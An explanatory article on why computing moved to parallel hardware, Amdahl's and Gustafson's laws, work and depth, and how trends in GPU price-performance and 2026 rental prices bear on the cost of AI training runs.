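# Cheaper parallel processors and the limits of parallel computation in AI training

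## Why computers gain speed by working in parallel, and what limits the gain

Parallel computing splits one task among many processing units that work at the same time. For decades it was mainly a tool of scientific laboratories, because until around 2005 ordinary computers got faster every year without it. Since then, computers have sped up only slowly on operations that must run in sequence because each needs the previous result. Meanwhile, the number of operations a chip can run at the same time has kept rising, and the price of each has kept falling.

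AI research has relied heavily on this change. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of chips at once, and forecasters use training compute, the total arithmetic in a training run, to estimate what future models will be able to do. How far training compute can grow depends partly on the price of parallel arithmetic. It also depends on how much of a training run has to happen in sequence, because adding chips doesn't shorten that part.

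The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as 2.5 × 0.3. A chip's speed is the number of these operations it performs per second, written FLOP/s.

In *Parallel Algorithms*, Blelloch and Maggs distinguish serial algorithms, which perform one operation at each step, from parallel algorithms, which perform many. Doubling every entry in a table of 10,000 numbers takes 10,000 steps on a serial machine, but a machine with 10,000 arithmetic units could do it in one step because no entry affects any other. Extra units would not speed up the calculation of a bouncing ball's path through 10,000 successive moments, because each position depends on the previous one.

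### Cores, vector units and graphics chips

A core is a part of a chip that can run its own stream of instructions. Desktop processors had one core until the mid-2000s. The Stanford lecture notes *CME 323* (Zadeh and Santucci, 2017) give 16 or 32 cores as examples for a machine built on Intel's designs. One core can unpack a video while another checks spelling, or they can all split the same job.

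Each core contains a second kind of parallel hardware, the vector unit, which applies one instruction to several numbers at once. This is called SIMD, for "single instruction, multiple data". A 512-bit vector unit holds sixteen 32-bit numbers, so a single instruction adds sixteen pairs. If the programmer can accept lower precision, meaning fewer bits per number, the same unit handles thirty-two 16-bit numbers. Every number in the group must undergo the same operation. A chip with 32 cores and one such unit in each can perform 512 of the 32-bit additions at a time, provided that the program has that many ready.

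The graphics processing unit, or GPU, takes the vector idea much further. It was first built to compute the colours of millions of pixels, a job made of small identical calculations, so its designers devoted most of the chip to simple arithmetic units and little to the machinery that helps one stream of instructions run fast. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, has 16,896 of these units, according to TU Berlin's *GPU Architecture for the Programmer*. Each can do one multiplication and one addition per clock tick, so at two billion ticks per second the chip can reach about 68 trillion FLOP/s.

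Nvidia calls these units "CUDA cores", a confusing name because they do not each run their own program. Google's *How to Think About GPUs* describes the H100 as 132 larger blocks, called streaming multiprocessors, attached to fast memory. These blocks, which each contain 128 of the small units, resemble the cores of an ordinary processor. The H100 is therefore closer to a chip with 132 cores and very wide vector hardware than to one with 16,896 cores. TU Berlin also warns against comparing chips by their number of CUDA cores, because clock speed, operations per tick and memory speed matter too. The RTX 4090, a card for gamers, has 16,384 of them, almost as many as the H100. Both chips also have separate circuits for multiplying matrices, which do most of the arithmetic in AI work. Highly parallel chips of this kind are called accelerators, a term that covers both GPUs and Google's TPUs, which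 Google designed for neural networks from the start.

### Why clock speeds stalled

A clock sets the pace of a processor's work, and for thirty years the easiest way to make a processor faster was to speed up its clock. Intel reached 2 GHz, or two billion ticks per second, in August 2001. In *The Free Lunch Is Over*, Herb Sutter (2005) calculated that a 10 GHz chip would have arrived by early 2005 if the earlier trend had continued. The fastest chips then on sale ran at about 3.4 GHz, and Intel had cancelled its planned 4 GHz model a few months earlier.

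Dennard scaling, a regularity named after Robert Dennard of IBM, had made the long rise possible. If a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor by a factor of 1.4 and lowers the voltage by the same factor, twice as many transistors fit on the same area, and each can switch 1.4 times as often. The power a transistor draws is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it must move per volt), times the voltage squared, times the switching rate. Capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4, the voltage squared falls by a factor of 2, and the rate rises by a factor of 1.4, so each transistor draws half as much power and the total heat stays the same. Manufacturers could repeat this every couple of years and get a denser, faster chip that ran no hotter. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) estimated that the performance of single processors grew roughly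 10,000 times over the 1980s and 1990s, without much increase in cost or power.

The scheme depends on lowering the voltage with each shrink, but the voltage stopped falling. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) gives two physical reasons: engineers found it hard to go below about 1 volt, and the insulating layer that controls a transistor leaks significant current once it is less than seven atoms thick. If the voltage stays constant, capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and the switching rate rises by the same factor, so each transistor draws as much power as it did before the shrink. Twice as many transistors then produce twice the heat. The National Research Council estimates that a mass-market chip can shed a few hundred watts at most, and a battery-powered device much less, so chips could not sustain even a few such doublings.

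Manufacturers could still make transistors smaller, however, so each generation gave them more transistors, but power limits kept them from running the chips faster. According to Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends*, doubling the transistors had previously allowed a more sophisticated core that did about 1.4 times as much work per clock cycle, while the clock also sped up by a factor of 1.4, for a total gain of about 2. Once clock speeds stopped rising, the same doubling gave a gain of only 1.4. Using the extra transistors for a second copy of the old core could in theory restore the gain to 2, for programs that could keep both copies busy. The National Research Council also reported that designers were finding less and less to improve in the internal workings of a single processor.

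Sources date the change differently, mostly because they count different symptoms. Sutter saw growth in Intel's clock speeds slow at the start of 2003, the National Research Council put the failure of the old strategy at 2004, and The Shape of Code puts the halt in clock frequency at 2007. A fair middle is 2005. The National Research Council found that the clock speed of single processors had increased by about 100 times per decade before 2004, and it expected about 2 times per decade afterwards.

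Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years, continued to hold after the growth in clock speed that people had come to associate with it ended. Rupp, in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, found that transistor counts were still growing exponentially when AMD's Epyc server processors reached 19 billion, and he expected the additional transistors to go into more cores. PCIM's *Final transistor count update of 2025* (2025) lists 184 billion for Apple's M3 Ultra, nearly ten times as many.

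### What Sutter told programmers

Sutter was an architect at Microsoft and chaired the committee that standardises the programming language C++. His article was a warning to people who wrote ordinary software. Until then, the author of a slow program could wait a year or two for customers to buy new machines, which ran the same code faster. This was the "free lunch" of the title. Sutter wrote that new chips would keep getting more powerful, but a program written as a single stream of instructions can use only one core, and that core would barely improve. To use the rest of the chip's power, programmers would have to redesign their programs.

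Sutter cautioned that two 3 GHz cores do not match a 6 GHz processor, because the cores spend time keeping their views of memory consistent and few programs divide neatly in two. He speculated that most users would notice an improvement from a second core mainly because it could run the spyware on their machines. He expected only larger caches, the fast memory on the chip itself, to keep speeding up old programs, since fetching data from main memory often took 10 to 50 times as long as fetching it from the cache. The printed version of his article, *A Fundamental Turn Toward Concurrency in Software*, added a list of problems with parallel programs. Some programs passed every test and ran well at customers' sites, but began to corrupt data when one customer installed a machine with two real processors. Others were safe but no faster than before, since all their parts waited for the same resource.

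*Software and the Concurrency Revolution*, which Sutter wrote with James Larus for ACM Queue, explains why some programs are much easier to divide than others. Independent work is the easiest. A web server, for example, answers thousands of visitors with copies of the same code that hardly interact. Regular work, in which the same operation applies everywhere but neighbouring results depend on each other, is harder but still manageable. In their example, a program replaces each point in a grid with the average of the four points around it, and must not change a point until its old value has been used to calculate its neighbours' new values. The typical desktop program is the hardest to divide, because its different tasks modify shared data in an unpredictable order. Compilers, the tools that translate programs into machine instructions, had not solved this problem. Sutter and Larus observed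 that a program written in serial style often uses a serial algorithm, which gives a compiler little parallelism to find.

Single-stream performance on standard tests did still rise slowly, and Rupp credits much of the gain to compilers that had begun to use vector units and extra cores automatically. But the software that gained most from the new hardware was software that programmers rewrote for it. Neural network software was in this group. Its arithmetic is regular in Sutter and Larus's sense, with the same operation repeated over large grids of numbers, and researchers soon began rewriting learning algorithms for many cores.

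### Amdahl's law

Rewriting a program to run in parallel speeds it up only to the extent that its work can be divided among processors. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made this point long before desktop computers had multicore chips, when he argued against the fashion for building machines out of many processors (Amdahl, 1967). He noted that about 40% of the instructions in real programs went on "data management housekeeping", a share that had barely changed in ten years. The housekeeping seemed to be serial by nature. A special-purpose system might halve it but was unlikely to cut it to a third. So even if everything else took no time, the whole program could run only five to seven times as fast.

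His paper contains no equation. The formula that now bears his name puts the argument in general form. Let a task take one unit of time on a single processor, and let s be the share of that time that goes on serial work. The remaining share, 1 − s, divides evenly among N processors. The new time is s + (1 − s)/N, and the speedup is the old time divided by the new:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a 100-minute task includes 5 minutes of serial work, s is 5%. On 1,000 processors, the other 95 minutes shrink to 5.7 seconds, but the 5 serial minutes remain, so the speedup is 19.6 times. Adding more processors can shorten only the 5.7 seconds, so the speedup can never exceed 20 times, or 1/s. The first 20 processors provide most of the benefit, with a speedup of 10.3 times, and the next 980 do not quite double it.

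Amdahl also argued against parallel machines on cost. He estimated that two processors sharing a memory needed about 2.2 times the hardware of one and delivered about 1.8 times the performance, whereas historical computer prices suggested that putting twice the hardware into a single machine made it four times as fast. In 1967 that was a strong reason to build one big processor. Today almost no amount of money will buy a core four times as fast. The main argument for parallel machines now is that there is no alternative, and Amdahl's formula still applies to them in full.

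### Gustafson's reply

*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported results that seemed to contradict Amdahl's formula. At Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Gustafson and his colleagues ran three practical programs, which simulated stresses in a beam, surface waves and an unstable fluid, on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial share of these programs was between 0.4% and 0.8%, so by Amdahl's formula the speedup should have been between about 110 and 200 times. The team measured speedups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016 times.

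The explanation is that they had not held the task fixed. People who get a bigger machine, Gustafson argued, rarely use it to finish yesterday's problem in a thousandth of the time. They run a finer or larger simulation and wait about as long as they did before. The parallel part of the work grows with the machine, while the serial part (loading the program, reading and writing files) stays roughly the same. So he started from the parallel machine and asked how long a single processor would need for the same enlarged task. If s′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, then

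scaled speedup = s′ + (1 − s′) × N

Suppose a program runs for 100 minutes on 1,000 processors, and 5 of those minutes are serial work. One processor would need 5 minutes for the serial work and 95,000 minutes for the rest, so the run would take about 950 times as long.

| Processors | Speedup with a fixed task, 5% serial on one processor | Speedup with an enlarged task, 5% serial on the parallel machine |
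|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 19.96 | 9,500 |

The two formulas in the table are consistent, but they use serial shares measured on different machines. In the enlarged task, the serial work is 5 minutes out of the 95,005 that one processor would need, or about 0.005%. Putting that share into Amdahl's formula gives 950 again. Gustafson's main claim is the empirical one that the serial share of useful tasks falls as the tasks grow. Justin Rattner of Intel made a similar point in a note to a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, writing that enlarging a problem reduces both the serial component and the coordination overhead to a negligible level. Checking whether this holds for a particular task requires a better description of the task than a single percentage.

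### Work and depth

Computer scientists describe a parallel algorithm by its work, the total number of operations, and its depth, the length of the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another.

Adding up 1,024 numbers shows the difference. The obvious method is to keep a running total and add the numbers to it one by one. That takes 1,023 additions, each of which needs the previous total, so the work and the depth are both 1,023 and a second processor would not help. Another method is to add the numbers in pairs. A first round of 512 simultaneous additions leaves 512 sums, a second round of 256 leaves 256, and so on until one number remains. The work is still 1,023 additions, but the depth drops to 10 rounds because halving 1,024 ten times gives 1.

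The trick works because addition is associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms does not affect the result. On a real computer, grouping does affect the last digits slightly, because the machine rounds after every operation. Both methods use the same hardware. The first was serial only because of how the programmer wrote the sum, and much of the progress in parallel computing has come from distinguishing such avoidable serial chains from those the computation requires.

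Work and depth together give a limit on running time. With P processors, where each operation takes one unit of time:

time ≤ work/P + depth

To prove the bound, we sort the operations into rounds so that everything within a round can happen at once. A round with m operations takes P processors m/P units of time, rounded up to a whole number, which adds less than one unit. Over all the rounds, the m/P terms add up to work/P, and the rounding adds at most the depth, which is the number of rounds. The result goes back to Brent's *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974), which proved a slightly tighter version. For the 1,024 numbers on 32 processors, the bound is about 42 units, and counting round by round gives 36. No schedule can beat the larger of work/P and the depth, so the simple bound is never more than twice the best possible time.

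Blelloch and Maggs call the ratio of work to depth the parallelism of an algorithm. It is the largest speedup that any number of processors can give, and here it is about 102. A list of 1,048,576 numbers is 1,024 times as long and needs about 1,024 times the work, but its depth is only 20, so its parallelism is over 52,000. This is a clear example of the pattern Gustafson relied on, in which work grows in proportion to the task and depth hardly grows. If depth grew as fast as work, enlarging the task would not increase its parallelism.

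Brent's bound leaves out the time that processors need to fetch data and communicate with one another. This matters a great deal in practice, because on a machine whose chips sit metres apart, moving numbers can take longer than adding them.

### What a training run consists of

A neural network is in effect a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters; a large language model has billions. The formula is organized in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix, which is a rectangular grid of parameters, then applies a simple operation and passes the results to the next layer. Training starts from random parameters. The program runs a batch of examples, such as passages of text, through all the layers and computes the loss, a measure of how far the network's predictions were from the right answers. It then works backwards from the last layer to the first,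 again mostly by multiplying matrices, to compute the gradient. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The program then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This whole process is one gradient step, and training often repeats it many thousands of times, with a new batch each time.

Nearly all the arithmetic is in the matrix multiplications, and few useful computations are more parallel. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns by the standard method takes about 137 billion operations. Each of the 16.8 million entries in the result can be computed independently. An entry is the sum of 4,096 products, which takes one round of multiplication and 12 rounds of adding in pairs, for a depth of 13. As *How to Scale Your Model* points out, matrix multiplication also performs far more arithmetic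 per byte of data than almost any other algorithm, and this advantage grows with the size of the matrices, so the arithmetic units spend less time waiting for data.

Processing examples in batches allows further parallelism. The gradient for a batch is the average of the gradients for its examples, so different chips can process different examples and then combine their results by the same sort of pairwise addition.

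Gradient steps must run in order because each one starts from the parameters that the previous one produced. Within a step, the layers also run in order, first forwards and then backwards. A run of 100,000 steps on a network of 100 layers therefore contains 20 million layer computations that must happen one after another. Chips can do more work in each computation, with larger matrices and larger batches, but they cannot start one until the previous one is done.

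Whether Amdahl's or Gustafson's law describes AI training depends on how the developer uses additional chips. Suppose a run takes 100 days on 1,000 chips, and 5 of those days go on work that extra chips do not speed up. If the developer moves the same run to 10,000 chips, Amdahl's law applies. The run takes 14.5 days, a gain of 6.9 times for ten times the hardware, and it can never take less than 5. If the developer keeps to 100 days and trains a larger model, Gustafson's law applies, and the run gets through about 9.6 times as much computation. AI companies have mostly used their growing stocks of chips to train larger models, which is a large part of why Amdahl's limit did not stop training compute from growing so fast.

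In a talk on Google's TPUs, Jouppi reported a scaling efficiency of 99% on three quarters of workloads, using up to about 3,000 fourth-generation chips. This means the programs ran at 99% of the speed they would reach if the work were divided perfectly among the chips. If the tasks grew along with the number of chips, serial work could take up to about 1% of the running time at this efficiency. For a task of fixed size, the serial share, measured on one chip, would have to be about three parts in a million.

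Gustafson's arithmetic, however, assumes that the serial part of a task stays the same size as the task grows, and training does not automatically meet that condition. A larger model usually needs more training data, and if the batch size stays the same, the number of gradient steps rises in proportion to the data. Those steps run one after another, so the serial part grows too. Extra chips then help only to the extent that the developer can fit the additional work into each step by using larger matrices or batches, and neither can grow indefinitely without drawbacks.

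## How much computation a dollar buys

Price-performance is the number of operations per second a chip can perform per dollar of its price, usually adjusted for inflation. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, and its matrix circuits can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A dollar therefore bought about 38 billion operations per second.

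How much computation a dollar buys depends heavily on which operations are counted. The H100's ordinary arithmetic units reach only about 68 trillion FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, so by that measure a dollar bought 2.6 billion FLOP/s, about a fifteenth of the figure for 16-bit numbers on the matrix circuits. The larger figure is closer to what AI developers get, since they now commonly train with 16-bit numbers on those circuits.

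### Why estimates differ

Most published estimates use peak speed, although no real program keeps every arithmetic unit busy all the time. The forecasting project AI Impacts (2017) argued that real speed falls short of the peak by a roughly constant factor over the years, so peak figures overstate speed but still give the right trend. This assumption is reasonable only if the memory that feeds the arithmetic units improves about as fast as the units do, but memory has improved much more slowly.

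Precision matters as much, since halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. If an analyst tracks 32-bit speed up to some year and 16-bit speed afterwards, the switch adds a doubling that doesn't speed up programs that need 32 bits.

Analysts also choose different chips. Some datasets list every chip model once, which gives a card that hardly anyone bought the same weight as the H100. Some analysts track only the cheapest computation on sale at each date, which is the relevant figure for a buyer who will accept any hardware. Others weight each chip by the money spent on it, which shows how much computation buyers as a group got per dollar.

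Gaming cards have a recommended retail price, but most data-centre chips do not. Nvidia typically publishes no retail price for its best data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate bulk deals. Epoch AI uses reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of orders to estimate what buyers paid. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) could not find launch prices for about a third of their chips and left those chips out of the per-dollar analysis.

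### The main estimates

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) combined several earlier datasets and concluded that FLOP/s per dollar had grown tenfold about every 7.7 years since the 1940s. Progress was faster in the 1980s and 1990s and slower in the two decades before. When AI Impacts looked at the years up to 2017, it found that FLOP/s per dollar for the cheapest hardware was growing only tenfold every 10 to 16 years. That range came from peak speeds and launch prices, mostly for Nvidia and AMD graphics cards. A ​second source, archived lists from the speed-test publisher Passmark, used measured speeds and the prices of the day. It gave a doubling time of 3.7 years, or tenfold about every 12 years, which is well inside the range from the first source.

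In 2022 Epoch AI repeated the exercise with 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and found that 32-bit price-performance doubled every 2.46 years. For 26 GPU models that researchers had used in well-known machine-learning papers, it doubled every 2.07 years. Epoch AI put little trust in this faster rate, because the difference was not statistically significant and laboratories with growing budgets may have moved from mid-range cards to better ones.

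| Estimate | Chips and weighting | Speed counted | Doubling time of performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2015 | Computers since the 1940s | FLOP/s | 2.3 years |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Cheapest GPUs up to 2017 | 32-bit peak | 3.0 to 4.8 years |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Near-cheapest GPUs up to 2017 | Passmark test | 3.7 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021, equal weight | 32-bit peak | 2.46 years |
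| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 32-bit peak | 2.07 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Best-value GPU in each month | 32-bit peak | 2.95 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025, equal weight | 32-bit peak | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | The same | 16-bit peak | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 accelerators, 2023–2025, weighted by spending | Peak times number of bits | 1.7 years |

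Much of the gap between AI Impacts' slow 2017 figure and Epoch AI's faster 2022 one comes from the choice of chips. AI Impacts tracked the cheapest computation on sale. When Epoch AI restricted its data to the best-value card in each month, its doubling time lengthened to 2.95 years, at the fast end of AI Impacts' range. The average card can improve faster than the best-value one for a while by catching up with it.

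The two 32-bit estimates that weight all cards equally both give a doubling time of about two and a half years, even though one covers gaming cards from three makers and the other only Nvidia's data-centre line. Counting 16-bit speed shortens the doubling time by half a year, because Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit matrices first and has favoured low precision since.

Inflation explains part of the remaining difference between 2.0 years and 1.7. Del Sozzo and colleagues left prices in the dollars of each year, whereas Epoch AI converted them to 2025 dollars, so a price that stayed the same counts as a fall. Without that adjustment, Epoch AI's growth rate is 45% a year instead of 49%, compared with 41% in the other study. The two estimates are then quite close, and about two years is a fair single figure for the doubling time of the hardware that AI developers buy, measured in computation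 per dollar.

### What buyers received between 2023 and 2025

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate deserves a closer look because it is the only one in the table that follows actual purchases. For each quarter, Epoch AI calculated

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

where both sums run over every type of chip sold in that quarter. Performance here means peak operations per second times the number of bits in each number. The unit is therefore bit-operations per second, and a chip that runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 gets the same score either way.

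By this measure, a dollar bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. A curve fitted to all twelve quarters rises by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The first and last quarters alone give a lower rate, about 40% a year, because a dollar bought slightly more in the first quarter than in the ones just after it.

The growth was uneven. Until mid-2024, performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year because buyers kept buying the same chips. In the second quarter of 2024, they spent about 70% of their money on the H100 and the closely related H200, and Epoch AI's price figure for these had fallen only from $30,000 to $28,000. Another 10% went on the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for export to China under American trade restrictions. The H20 gave about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100,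 which lowered the average.

Nvidia's Blackwell generation first appears in the sales data in the last quarter of 2024, with a fifth of spending. A year later its share was almost four fifths. Of the two main Blackwell products, the GB200 gave 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, and the GB300 gave 2.33 times as much. As buyers switched, average performance per dollar roughly doubled within a year. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, compared with a 23% gain from 2023 to 2024.

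The whole trend thus comes from one change of hardware generation. Computation per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then grew by 100% a year. The 49% rate is best read as an average over one full Nvidia product cycle, and three years of data are too few to show whether it is faster than the historical rate.

Epoch AI also compares chips released nine years apart. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did when Nvidia launched it in 2016, but it performs about 200 times as well, so it delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar. That is a doubling every 1.7 years, the same rate as in the shorter series. Performance per dollar improved even though chips became more expensive, because performance rose much faster than price.

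However, multiplying by the number of bits does not fully remove the effect of falling precision. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the B300, a close relative of the GB300, performs 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits, more than three times as many instead of the usual two. In bit-operations, that is 36,000 trillion per second at 8 bits and 56,000 trillion at 4. The P100's best rate, 19 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, is 304 trillion bit-operations. By this measure, the new chip is about 184 times as fast as the P100 with 4-bit numbers and about 118 times as fast with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's factor of 200 fits only the 4-bit rate. For a developer who trains at 16 bits, computation per dollar has increased a little over 20 times since the P100, doubling about every two years.

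### Why Google's and Amazon's chips look cheaper

Google's TPU v6e is the best value in Epoch AI's data, with 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, nearly six times the H100's figure. Amazon's Trainium2 provides more than four times as much per dollar as the H100. Even so, most of the world's spending went to Nvidia.

Much of the gap may come from accounting. Nvidia sells its chips to other companies, so Epoch AI used the selling price, which includes Nvidia's profit. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres and did not sell them in the years Epoch AI covers, so for these Epoch AI used what the two companies pay the manufacturers. That is the right price for Google when it trains its own models, but an outside developer pays Google's rental rates, which include a margin missing from the data.

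TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) gives Nvidia's gross margin for the quarter as 74.8%, so production costs are about a quarter of sales. If the same share held for the GB300, then at cost it would offer about four times as much performance per dollar as it does at its selling price. That would be about nine times as much as an H100 at its selling price, and comfortably more than the TPU v6e. This rough calculation doesn't rank the two companies' engineering, because the margin covers everything Nvidia sells and the TPU is an older design. But it does mean that the table of prices cannot show that TPUs are cheaper to make.

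Epoch AI's prices also cover only the accelerator itself. A working cluster needs servers, cables, buildings and electricity as well.

### Nvidia's data-centre chips since 2007

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT studied a narrower range of hardware than Epoch AI's broad surveys. They collected specifications for 102 data-centre GPUs, all made by Nvidia, which has more than 90% of that market, and fitted an exponential curve to each characteristic.

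| Characteristic | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62.3% | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit speed | 51.4% | 1.67 years |
| Memory capacity | 23.4% | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 years |
| Launch price | 14.8% | 5.03 years |
| Rated power | 4.6% | 15 years |

Speed grew by a factor of 1.623 a year and price by a factor of 1.148, so speed per dollar should have grown by a factor of 1.623/1.148, or about 41% a year. Fitting speed per dollar directly, on the chips with known prices, gives 40.8%.

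The rated power looks almost flat because most of the cards fit a standard slot that can supply only about 300 watts. But the power of Nvidia's best chip in each year rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025, and its price grew by 22.7% a year. Buyers of the best chips got more speed, but their speed per dollar improved two or three percentage points a year more slowly than across the whole range.

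Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the chip can fetch from the memory beside it. Dividing operations per second by memory bandwidth gives the number of operations the chip can perform in the time it takes to fetch one byte. At 16 bits, operations per second grow by 62.3% a year and bandwidth by 22.6%, so the ratio grows by about 32% a year. Fitting a trend directly to the ratio gives 32.5%. At that rate, the ratio doubles every two and a half years and rises about 17-fold in a decade.

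The P100 could do about 26 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte. On the fitted trend, a 2025 chip could do more than 300. A program that performs 50 operations on each byte it fetches would have kept all of a P100's arithmetic units busy, but would leave most of the 2025 chip's units idle. Large matrix multiplications avoid this problem. Programs that spend their time fetching data are better measured by bandwidth per dollar, which grew by only 7.8% a year, doubling about every nine years. For these programs, FLOP/s per dollar greatly overstates how much cheaper they have become to run.

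This undermines AI Impacts' assumption that real speed stays at a constant fraction of the peak. The assumption can still hold for training if developers keep making their matrices larger or find other ways to reuse each byte they fetch.

### "Huang's law" and falling precision

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has described much faster progress than any of these studies found. In 2024, Nvidia presented a version of "Huang's law" in which AI computing increased 1,000 times over eight years, or 138% a year. It compares the P100 of 2016, which performs 19 trillion operations per second, with the B200 of 2024, a Blackwell chip that performs 20,000 trillion.

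Del Sozzo and colleagues object that these numbers are for different kinds of operation. The P100's figure is for 16-bit numbers, while the B200's is for 4-bit numbers and assumes sparsity, a feature that skips multiplications by zero and doubles the peak speed if at least two of every four values are zero. Going from 16 bits to 4 typically accounts for a factor of 4, and sparsity for a factor of 2. Without these two factors, the B200 performs about 2,500 trillion operations per second, about 130 times the P100's figure. That is still growth of about 84% a year, partly because the comparison starts just before Nvidia introduced its matrix circuits in 2017.

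The objection is stronger when applied to the future, because extrapolating Huang's law assumes that designers can keep halving the number of bits per number indefinitely. They can go from 16 bits to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, but networks would probably stop learning well before 1 bit, since a 4-bit number can take only 16 values.

Falling precision is still real progress for a developer whose network learns equally well with numbers stored in fewer bits. Halving the precision doubles the arithmetic a dollar buys, and each number takes half the memory and half the time to fetch. It makes sense to count each halving as a one-off gain and exclude it from the growth rate.

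Del Sozzo and colleagues do not hold precision fully constant. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the early part of the 16-bit series uses 32-bit speeds, and the change of format adds to the measured growth. They defend this choice by noting that older chips had to run 16-bit work at 32-bit speed. Their 32-bit series has a similar flaw, since from 2020 it uses the matrix circuits' TF32 format, which keeps only 19 of the 32 bits when it multiplies. Growth at constant precision must have been somewhat slower than either figure.

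### From the price of a chip to the cost of a training run

Price-performance is a chip's speed per dollar of purchase price. The cost of a training run is the price of all the arithmetic it performs. To calculate that cost from price-performance, we need to know how long each chip works and how well the program uses it. Rental prices make this easier because they are already in dollars per hour.

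Suppose a developer rents H100s at $3 an hour each, and the program achieves 40% of the peak of 10^15 FLOP/s. In an hour, one chip performs

10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP

and a dollar buys a third of that, or 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP then costs 10^26 / (4.8 × 10^17), or about $210 million. It takes 69 million chip-hours, which is about 32,000 chips for 90 days. The cost is proportional to the rent and inversely proportional to utilisation. At 30% utilisation the same run would cost about $280 million. None of this includes salaries, data or the smaller experiments that come before a large run.

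Buying a chip costs much less per hour of use than renting one, but the purchase price is only part of the cost of ownership. An H100 that cost $26,000 and runs continuously for four years costs 74 cents an hour, and at that rate the chips for the run come to about $51 million. To get that rate, the developer would have to buy all 32,000 chips at the start, for more than $800 million, and find other work for them after the 90 days. The 74 cents also leaves out servers, the network, the building, electricity, staff, interest and idle time. A rental company has to recover all of these costs and make a profit.

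The hourly cost also depends on how long the chip lasts. Spreading the purchase price over six years instead of four lowers it to 49 cents an hour. In 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming that AI chips last longer than they do. If old chips quickly became worthless, he would be right, and owners would have to recover their money through higher rents in the early years. The 2026 rental market provides some evidence against his claim.

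### Rental prices in 2026

The price of renting an H100 fell steadily until late 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and publishes its record on its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* page. In the first half of 2023, the middle half of one-year contracts cost between $2.70 and $3.40 an hour. By October 2025, that range had fallen to $1.45 to $1.95. People in the industry expected prices to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived.

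According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the typical one-year contract for a chip more than three years old rose almost 40%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A dollar spent on such a contract in March therefore bought 28% less arithmetic than in October. Some customers renewed contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis sells market data and helps customers find GPUs to rent, so it profits from interest in this market, but it also sees unpublished negotiated prices.

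Over the same months, SemiAnalysis's composite index hardly moved, going from $2.84 in October to $2.80 in March. The index combines posted prices with the company's contract survey and gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies. It probably stayed flat because providers seldom change their posted prices for short-term, on-demand rentals. When demand rises, the chips sell out before the posted prices change. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February 2026, so from then on part of the index reflected prices that new customers could not get.

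Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, examined the posted prices of 52 providers in May 2026 and also found that rates for the H100 and H200 had stayed in a narrow band. Rates for the newest GPUs had roughly doubled in a year, partly because the largest cloud companies, which charge three to six times as much as the cheapest specialist providers, had begun to list them.

Ornn, a trading platform for AI computing, publishes an index that moves much faster. The investor Tunguz reported in late April that its price for a B200 had risen from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95. By 7 September it was $6.75, according to 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, a report for a South Korean news site. The H100 was $3.28 that day, up 22% in a month, although its price had moved between about $2.50 and more than $3 within 30 days. Because the index is so volatile, a 22% rise in it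 means less than a 40% rise in year-long contracts.

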